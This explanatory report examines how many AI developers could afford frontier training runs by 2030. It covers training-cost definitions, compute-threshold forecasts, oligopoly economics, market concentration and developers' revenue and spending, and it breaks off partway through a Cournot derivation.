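# How many developers will be able to afford frontier AI training by 2030?

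## What do these forecasts claim, and what does it mean to afford a training run?

Frontier AI training means training the most capable AI models of a given time. Companies do this by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for months, and the cost has risen steeply over the past decade. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many forecasters expect the cost to keep rising until only a few organisations can afford it.

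The mildest form of this expectation gives no number. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to keep up. In a more specific version, two or three firms, or a few alliances backed by hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft), will be paying $10 billion to $100 billion for a single run by 2030. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). His forecast covers all AI computing, not only training.

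Figures above $100 billion go back at least to 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported a trend line from Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI that put the cost of training at $140 billion in 2030. Sevilla called the line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

The number of developers matters to competition because almost everyone else who uses AI buys it from them. Brookings, a think tank, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, has described the market for general-purpose models as an oligopoly and blamed the cost of developing them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a legal scholar, argue that a little market power in AI may do good, since the industry innovates quickly with only a few players. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that a country without its own developers depends on foreign ones, which exposes it to their prices,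 to interruptions of service and to other governments' export controls. Cottier and colleagues point out that a few developers could coordinate more easily on safety, but that the public would have little say over what they do. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, too, has told an interviewer he is deeply uneasy about how quickly power has gathered in a few companies, which he put down partly to chance.

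### What a training run buys

A frontier AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. In training, chips run the network on enormous numbers of examples and adjust the weights to reduce the error in its output. Pre-training, the long first stage, teaches the network general patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data. Post-training then prepares the model for use, for instance by having it practise on problems and rewarding good answers. A training run is one continuous use of many chips to produce a model, and the final run is the one that produces the released version. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP.

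Most of the money goes on hardware. In the runs that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost on average, other server components 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. Those figures exclude research staff. When the same researchers examined four models from the earliest experiments to publication, staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 in 2020 and 284 to GPT-4 in 2023.

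Developers keep enlarging training runs because larger runs have fairly reliably produced better models. Researchers call the measured regularities scaling laws, and under them each further step of improvement requires multiplying the computing used. A developer can do this with more chips, better chips or longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018, but a developer that cannot wait any longer for a run to finish has to add chips instead. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier capabilities tend to become widely available in less than a year, so a leading developer that stops improving its models soon has nothing distinctive to sell.

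The rule has exceptions. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. In its rough illustration, spending $2 million on post-training with those methods let a model with $20 million of pre-training match one with $200 million of pre-training.

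### One project, four prices

People who quote "the cost of training" may have any of four sums in mind. The table sets them out for an invented developer.

| Sum | What it covers | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Run cost | Hardware wear, energy and networking used up by one run | $1 billion |
| Research compute | A year's computing for developing models, including experiments and failed attempts | $5 billion |
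| Cluster cost | Buying and housing all the chips on which the run takes place | $10 billion |
| Total company spending | A year's research compute, plus serving customers, staff, sales and the rest | $13 billion |

Suppose the developer builds a cluster whose servers draw 230 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that such data centres typically have a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, electrical equipment and land. The cluster therefore costs about $10 billion to build. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and operating a large data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. This figure spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment and includes a charge for the capital tied up in it. At that rate, the cluster costs just under $2 billion a year, and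 a six-month final run costs about $1 billion, including less than $70 million for electricity.

The cluster used for a training run often costs more than ten times as much as the run itself. Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of a run as the value the chips lose during it, plus energy. They assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in the first year, so a 90-day run on new chips uses up roughly 8 percent of the purchase price. They estimate that GPT-4's run cost $40 million and that the hardware behind it cost $800 million. The chips can be used for other work afterwards, but someone had to raise the $800 million, or secure a commitment for it, before the run.

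Research compute also costs more than the final run because, before that run, a developer tries out ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins, but they suggest that more compute goes to experiments than Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024, when they took the total compute behind a model to be 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. If the final run is a fifth of the invented developer's research compute, the developer's research compute costs $5 billion for the year. Its own cluster supplies less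 than $2 billion of this, and it rents the rest. If the final run is a tenth, the total would be $10 billion.

Run cost and research compute can move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total computing behind it was probably larger because OpenAI was spending more on experiments. Someone tracking only run cost would have concluded that frontier models were getting cheaper to develop.

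Total company spending includes all other costs as well. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the invented developer does the same, serving users costs another $5 billion, and $3 billion for salaries, sales and offices brings the year's total to $13 billion. That total already includes depreciation on the $10 billion cluster, so adding the cluster's price would count the depreciation twice.

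So newspapers can correctly describe the same effort as a $1 billion model, a $5 billion research programme or a $10 billion project. Even the $1 billion figure depends on assumptions. The same six-month run costs about $1.5 billion if the developer assumes its computing equipment lasts three years, and about $0.8 billion if it assumes seven. A developer that rents also pays the owner's profit margin. At Patel's going rate of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, the run would cost between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. The length of the run matters as much, and Epoch AI's study of future runs allows for two to nine months.

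Real runs are harder to price because developers publish little about them. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but an estimate of "about half a billion dollars" could easily be off by a factor of two.

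### Three meanings of "afford"

In the simplest sense, an organisation can afford a training run if it has the cash. A developer that builds its own cluster needs enough to cover the cluster cost, most of it before the model exists. A developer that rents needs enough to pay for its research compute as the bills arrive, but cloud companies often ask for a compute commitment, a contract over several years that the developer may have to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Renting avoids the large upfront purchase, but the developer still has to pay more than the run cost.

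Few independent developers have enough cash to pay for a frontier training run, so for them affording one means being able to raise the money. They sell shares, borrow, or persuade a cloud company to build the data centre by promising to rent it. How much they can raise this way depends on how much confidence investors, lenders and cloud companies have in them. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their research, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) write that investment could be a bottleneck, because developers will struggle to buy enough hardware to stay on the trend unless investors believe the returns will justify the cost.

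In the strictest sense, a developer can afford a training run only if it expects to earn the money back. Sales have to cover the experiments as well as the final run before rivals catch up. The developer must order computing capacity well before it knows how much its customers will buy, so it can fail even if it is right about the eventual size of the market. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports Amodei's warning that if a growth forecast is off by just one year, "then you go bankrupt".

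A forecast that only lists the organisations with $10 billion to spare will include some that don't intend to train a frontier model and leave out some that will train one. Apple has plenty of cash but chose to partner with Google for the AI models it needs, a case Brookings cites to show how few companies enter this market. A start-up with almost no cash may raise billions. A government can pay for a run that will never earn a profit if it wants the model for other reasons.

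### Where the frontier lies, and whom to count

The narrowest definition counts only developers that can match the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) shows how this caps the number. If the largest run uses half of all the computing that goes into that year's released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a 5 percent share leaves room for twenty. In the paper's data, the share has varied widely, from 46 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 percent for Google's Minerva in 2022. The cap is only an arithmetic limit and doesn't account for whether twenty developers would want to pay. The largest run also does not always produce the best model, so by this definition GPT-5 would have fallen short of the frontier set by its predecessor.

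A wider definition, which Kumar and Manning also use, includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run costs $10 billion, one costing about $1 billion qualifies. The training compute of frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. This definition is therefore generous, since a model at the bottom of the range uses about as much compute as the leaders' largest models did a year and a half earlier. Cottier and colleagues instead count a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. Their rule works well for tracking costs over time, but it is useless for counting frontier models, because there will always be ten.

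One can also ignore size and count the developers whose models are within a set number of months of the best in capability. This is the natural measure for a customer, and it includes followers, developers that reach a given capability later and usually more cheaply. A three-month limit may include only a handful of developers, and a one-year limit many more. The OECD instead counts developers whose models offer the highest quality at a given price, and finds that their number has risen from two to eight in three years. Some of those eight may qualify because their models are cheap, which is good for buyers but does not show that eight organisations could pay for a frontier training run.

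The last choice is whether to count developers or funding groups. A funding group is a developer plus the cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors whose money or credit its training depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips but also need them for other things, so a parent's wealth overstates what its laboratory can use.

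These groups overlap. Google owns one frontier developer and rents chips to two of its rivals, and Amazon also supplies OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a competing developer that is now part of SpaceX. If five developers depend on the same three backers, customers still have five suppliers to choose from, but two of those suppliers could disappear at once if one backer stopped paying.

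## How many developers do forecasters expect, and how do they arrive at the number?

In late 2026 three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, trade the lead in AI capability. Nathan Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, calls the frontier a "three-lab race" in *The State of AI Report 2026*. He was describing October 2026, not predicting 2030. A forecast of three or four frontier developers in 2030 therefore implies little change, with hardly any new developers reaching the frontier. But the present count is less settled than Benaich's phrase suggests.

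### Who is at the frontier now

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's best model scored 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 46. The best models whose weights anyone could already download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. The number of frontier developers on that day depends on how far below the top score the cutoff is.

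| Distance from the top score | Developers included |
|---|---|
| 1 point | Two: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 8 points | Three, with Google |
| 12 points | At least four, with Moonshot AI |
| 26 points | At least six, with DeepSeek and Z.ai |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). New releases from OpenAI and Anthropic soon overtook it. By 18 November Google was third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

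Earlier in September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index. A single release on 30 September closed the gap, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as a return to the top three. So a 12-point gap may mean that a developer can't keep up, or that it is between releases.

Changing the tests can also move developers in or out of the group. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the older index, but four weeks later they scored 50 and 57 on the new one. The switch also widened the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight developer from 3 points to 12. The wider gaps are probably closer to the truth, because Artificial Analysis had moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Differences of a point or two mean little on any index. *The Epoch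 Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's own index, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. It also gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although Artificial Analysis had ranked Opus 5.5 just above Astra.

The order is different when models are ranked by popularity on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of the Arena results, has Google in the top three places in mid-November, Meta fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, also from Moonshot AI, was 22nd, but only 39 points behind the leader. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100.

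Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI trail the three leaders but are close enough to win on particular tasks. In October, all three trailing developers had models that beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. Meta and Moonshot AI each held first place on at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, as did each of the three leaders. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are further back. These scores don't convert neatly into months behind the leaders or account for what each developer spent.

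### "Three, maybe four"

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, which he said has "three, maybe four" players, and said he expected the same of AI.

Amodei bases his argument on why industries become concentrated. A monopoly such as Facebook's usually comes from network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others, while high entry costs lead to a small group of firms. A newcomer to cloud computing might need $100 billion, and its backers would also have to bet that it could match skills the existing firms had built up over years. If it succeeded, its arrival would reduce the profits that had attracted it. Amodei thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which would help several developers stay profitable.

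He also appealed to the Cournot equilibrium, a standard economic model of a market with few firms. Each firm limits its output because producing more would lower the price of everything it sells, so the price stays above the cost of production. In the simplest version, with identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each of *n* firms earns 4*M*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *M* is what a monopolist would earn. New firms enter as long as these earnings cover their fixed costs.

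Suppose a monopolist could earn $400 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $100 billion. Three developers would earn $100 billion each, just enough to cover that cost. A fourth would cut everyone's earnings to $64 billion, so it would stay out. There would be room for seven developers if the fixed cost were $25 billion, or if the market were four times as large. If the cost and the market both quadrupled, there would again be room for three.

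The Cournot model explains how a few firms can avoid competing their profits away, but it doesn't produce the number three, which Amodei takes from the cloud market. The example also shows that rising training costs reduce the number of developers only if they grow faster than the profits available to cover them, so a forecast can't rely on rising costs alone.

In the interview, Patel objected that the three leading firms were not making a profit at the time, and that advances in AI methods spread unusually fast, which ought to help newcomers. Amodei replied that each model earns back its own cost, but the company loses money because it is already paying for a much larger successor. He partly conceded the second point, saying that if AI systems learn to produce new models themselves, the ability to build them could spread through the whole economy. He thinks this would happen well after AI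 has reached the level of human geniuses.

Amodei gave no year for his estimate. He was describing a settled market in which spending on training has levelled off, and that may come later than 2030. He also has an interest in the answer, because he runs one of the three leading developers and was explaining why it would become profitable, having told investors to expect profits from 2028. His reasons for expecting a small group are fairly careful, but he based the choice of three or four, rather than, say, six, on an analogy he offered in conversation.

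Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most usable computing power by the end of 2028, which suggests even fewer frontier developers. But Google or Meta could still train a frontier model with a modest part of the rest, provided they didn't need it for something else.

### Counting models by the size of their training runs

Kumar and Manning used data to forecast how many models would fall under laws that use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a framework issued by the Biden administration used 10²⁶. The forecast runs to 2028 and has five steps.

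1. They project the total computing used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates: 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3-fold, from past training runs. The lower estimate gets three times the weight.
2. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Experiments and serving users take the rest.
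3. They assume that the year's largest run takes somewhere between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute, with a middle value of about 16 percent.
4. They divide the training compute among runs of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore get about 90 percent, the next size band down gets 9 percent, and so on.
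5. A program draws models at random from each band until it has used up the compute, and repeats the exercise 1,000 times.

The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that covers 90 percent of the repetitions. The counts are cumulative, so a model released in 2025 still counts in 2028.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
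| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 0 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 0 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 3 (0–8) |

The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 35 for 2028. With a tighter limit of about a factor of three, the middle result is 6 to 8 models a year.

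A rough calculation shows why the number hardly changes. Let *s* be the largest run's share of training compute. Models within a factor of ten of that run use 90 percent of the compute. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 39 percent as large as the largest. The number of models is then 0.9 divided by 0.39*s*, or about 2.3/*s*, which doesn't depend on the total amount of compute. If *s* is 16 percent, the formula gives between 14 and 15 models, almost exactly the published result. It gives four or five if *s* is 50 percent, and 46 if *s* is 5 percent.

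The count near the frontier therefore depends almost entirely on the share Kumar and Manning assumed for the largest run in the third step. Past shares varied too widely to give them much guidance. They favoured lower shares for the future because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Of those three, only xAI still competes with the leaders. Someone who expects fewer developers to train at that scale would choose a higher share and get a smaller count from the same method.

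The two researchers tested their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90 percent ranges. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the test supports it less than a test on new data would. Their database also covers only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. This matters less near the frontier, where nearly every model is notable.

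### How hundreds of models can come from a narrow field

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends the count to 2030, starting from spending on hardware. In its middle scenario, the hardware for the largest run costs about $200 billion in 2030, after growing roughly threefold a year. With better chips and longer runs, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then extrapolates the number of notable models released each year and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run. It projects 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

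Those two figures are compatible because the threshold is fixed while the frontier moves. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year for five years, it would be about 2,000 times that threshold. A model that just passed the threshold in 2030 would be as far from the frontier as a small research project is today, and under Epoch AI's hardware assumptions it would need about a quarter of the chip spending that such a model needed in 2025. The count is cumulative, so it also includes models that their developers have withdrawn. Changing the assumed number of models near the frontier made little difference to Epoch AI's count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030.

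Even the smaller figure of 11 is a count of models, not developers. A company may train several large models in a year, and in October 2026 the five highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eleven models could come from eleven developers, or from three that each train three or four. Epoch AI counts all versions built on the same pre-trained model as one, but it counts separate runs by the same company separately. It named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for later work.

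Epoch AI does give a number of developers in its conservative scenario, where AI progress disappoints, the largest cluster costs only $30 billion in 2030, and one or two developers sustain spending at that level. They produce about three models a year near the frontier, while the total number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still reaches 61. Epoch AI chose this scenario to mark the low end of the plausible range, and says its combination of low spending and high concentration isn't necessarily likely. Amodei expects few developers because entry will be so expensive, whereas in this scenario the frontier is comparatively cheap and there are few developers because most investors have lost interest.

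The aggressive case includes a $1 trillion cluster, 56 models near the frontier in 2030, and 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. In March 2025, Epoch AI also asked 13 of its staff how much the largest training run would cost in 2028 and how many models would be near the largest run in 2027. Their average answers roughly match the scenarios, so the scenarios reflect staff judgment as well as past trends. The projections did reasonably well in tests on past data. On average, they missed the number of new models above high compute thresholds by 5 when projecting two years ahead and by 8.5 when projecting five years ahead.

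None of this shows that anyone would pay to train 11 frontier models a year. With similar chips and run lengths, a model at the bottom of the factor-of-ten band would need a cluster costing about $20 billion, and one at the top would need a $200 billion cluster. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion after checking whether the world could supply enough power for all the projected training. To judge whether there would be enough money, it relied on AI revenue having recently grown about as fast as investment. That growth makes one very large run more plausible, but it doesn't show how many companies will have enough revenue to fund their own.

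### Four markets, two of them narrow

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla who wants to keep the market open, examines what would decide how many developers survive. Gahntz describes four possible futures without settling on one. They differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive model.

Two of the futures require enormous capital, and both imply few developers. In "Big AI", larger training runs keep producing better models, each generation needs more computing power and proprietary data, and customers can't easily replace a leading model with another. This is close to what Amodei describes. Gahntz considers it the only one of the four that would justify the very high valuations of the frontier developers.

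In "Brent Crude AI", a scenario named after a grade of crude oil, frontier models are nearly identical, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to make them. The scenario is useful because it shows that interchangeable products can come from only a few producers. It may even support fewer developers than Big AI does. When products are identical and firms compete on price, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price barely covers the cost of serving customers, leaving nothing to pay for training. Only developers with other income or a rich parent company could stay in the market for long.

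In "Generic AI", the cost of training and serving capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up, much as many manufacturers can sell a drug after its patent expires. In "Specialized Frontiers", general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, but developers with data from a particular industry keep an advantage there. There could then be dozens of successful developers but only two or three in each industry. Whether that counts as a large number of competitors depends on whether one still recognises a single frontier. Cloud companies and chip suppliers do well in all four futures, so even a large number of developers could depend on a few groups for funding.

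Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which way the market is heading. In Artificial Analysis's October results, five developers led on different tests, which suggests some specialisation. In the same results, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so customers who regard the two as interchangeable have little reason to pay for Claude. The wide gap between the leaders and the best downloadable models instead suggests a move towards Big AI.

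### Falling concentration among the models people use

The strongest statistical evidence against a narrowing market comes from sales of access to finished models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimated suppliers' market shares over three years and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to nearly five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

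Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities have less reason to intervene. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because Du had no data on how much customers bought and inferred market shares from proxies. Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated", which is true only if the cut-off for "highly concentrated" is 2,500. American authorities lowered that cut-off to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and by that standard the market was still highly concentrated.

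The decline is also compatible with what Amodei expects. The four largest firms still had 81 percent of the market in early 2026, down from about 95 percent. Most of the change came from OpenAI losing its dominance, and a market can go from one dominant firm to four large ones without becoming open to a tenth firm.

More importantly, Du measured who sells the use of models, and developers behind the frontier can sell a great deal without training frontier models. Du's price data suggest that competition has been strongest among cheap models. Prices for the cheapest class halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for the most expensive class did not fall steadily, although that sample had only 12 prices.

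Cheap rivals can still put pressure on the leading developers. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du counts the arrival of this new supplier as evidence that competition works. But a frontier developer that has to match these prices earns less from each model and has less to spend on the next training run. Competition to sell AI services could therefore increase while fewer companies can afford frontier training.

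## Can AI revenue pay for frontier training runs?

The largest AI developers already have enough revenue to pay for a $10 billion training run. Anthropic's sales were $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $100 billion run would cost more than the current annual revenue of either Anthropic or OpenAI, and the research behind it would cost several times as much as the run itself. Whether sales can cover these costs by 2030 depends on how fast the market grows and how many developers share it.

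### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it applied to list on the Nasdaq. In the first half of the year it had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A week later it added third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) details in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

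| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents per dollar of compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The ratio slipped in the third quarter because demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The operating loss also includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net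 losses in the headlines, including $80.7 billion for the first half, come mostly from a change in the book value of convertible notes and used no cash. Free cash flow in the first half was positive, at about $3.45 billion.

These compute figures combine training with serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. For 2025, Epoch AI uses projections obtained by The Information, in which Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion and had revenue of $4.5 billion. Training took about $4.1 billion, or 91 cents per dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, training and serving together took only 48 cents per dollar.

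OpenAI's accounts look much worse. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue, according to Financial Times figures summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Research and development cost about $19 billion, nearly 1.5 times its revenue, and sales and marketing cost almost $6 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss shrank relative to its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while the loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Those figures imply that costs rose by 24 percent and revenue by 49 percent. If both kept up that pace, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. But the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese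 financial site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Run-rate revenue, usually one month's revenue scaled up to a year, is even less reliable. In October OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes this as $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before.

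### OpenAI's projections to 2030

In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Over those five years it planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). IT之家 reports that OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue over the same period. Planned spending on compute and infrastructure would therefore slightly exceed total revenue, even before researchers' pay.

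Partners finance much of the construction, so the cash shortfall is smaller than those totals suggest. This also explains how OpenAI's compute target could rise during 2026 while its projected negative free cash flow fell. The target was around $600 billion when OpenAI gave it to investors in February and $856 billion in July, though the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. The projected negative free cash flow went from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion. Under the July plan, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would run out in 2028.

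By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was close to on track for its projected revenue of $36 billion that year. It had taken in about $22 billion in the first nine months and needed nearly $14 billion in the last quarter, while its September run rate corresponds to about $12.5 billion a quarter. The later years are harder to judge. Reaching $350 billion in 2030 would take average growth of 77 percent a year. OpenAI has grown much faster than that so far, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

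### How long can revenue keep growing like this?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed that mark easily. Epoch AI (2026) puts their combined revenue run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth sped up as the companies got bigger, from an annualized rate of 3.1-fold to 4.7-fold and then 7.5-fold. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold since each reached $1 billion.

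Spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). Anthropic's revenue has therefore grown faster than its compute spending, while OpenAI's has grown at about the same rate as its own spending and so isn't catching up. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about 1.4 times the revenue it projected for the year.

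You and Bye write that it would be natural to expect revenue growth to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, and finally to the 20 or 30 percent of a mature technology company, but they leave open when or whether this will happen. They offer two readings of 2026. Coding agents may have become useful enough late in 2025 to set off a burst of sales, much as ChatGPT did in 2023, and this burst will fade. Or each new level of capability may open another market. They distinguish the two by whether revenue comes from more customers adopting existing AI or from progress in the models. Adoption of existing AI slows after a few years, while progress could keep adding customers for as long as it lasts.

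Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has since dropped from 144 percent to 47 percent, which would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, regards the slowdown as a return to the pace of the whole AI economy, whose revenue he puts at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the level of a year earlier. From there, growth of 30 percent a year would bring AI revenue to about $1 trillion in late 2030. However, Azhar's total covers much more than frontier models, and much of it will never reach a frontier developer.

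### How many developers can a trillion dollars support?

The Cournot model, which Amodei used to explain why a few AI companies could stay profitable, also gives the maximum number of companies the market can support. That number depends on *S*, the amount buyers spend each year, and *F*, the amount each developer must spend each year to have a frontier model at all.

Suppose *N* developers sell the same product, and each pays *c* to serve one unit. Buyers spend *S* in total whatever the price, so if the developers together supply *Q* units, the price is *S*/*Q*. Each developer decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given.

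1. A developer that supplies *q* units earns *q*(*S*/*Q* − *c*) before fixed costs.
2. It expands until another unit would add nothing to its profit. This happens when *S*/*Q* − *Sq*/*Q*² = *c*. The middle term is the revenue it loses on everything else it sells when its own output pushes down the price.
3. With equal developers, *q* is *Q*/*N*, and the condition becomes price × (1 − 1/*N*) = *c*. The margin over the cost of serving is therefore 1/*N* of the price.
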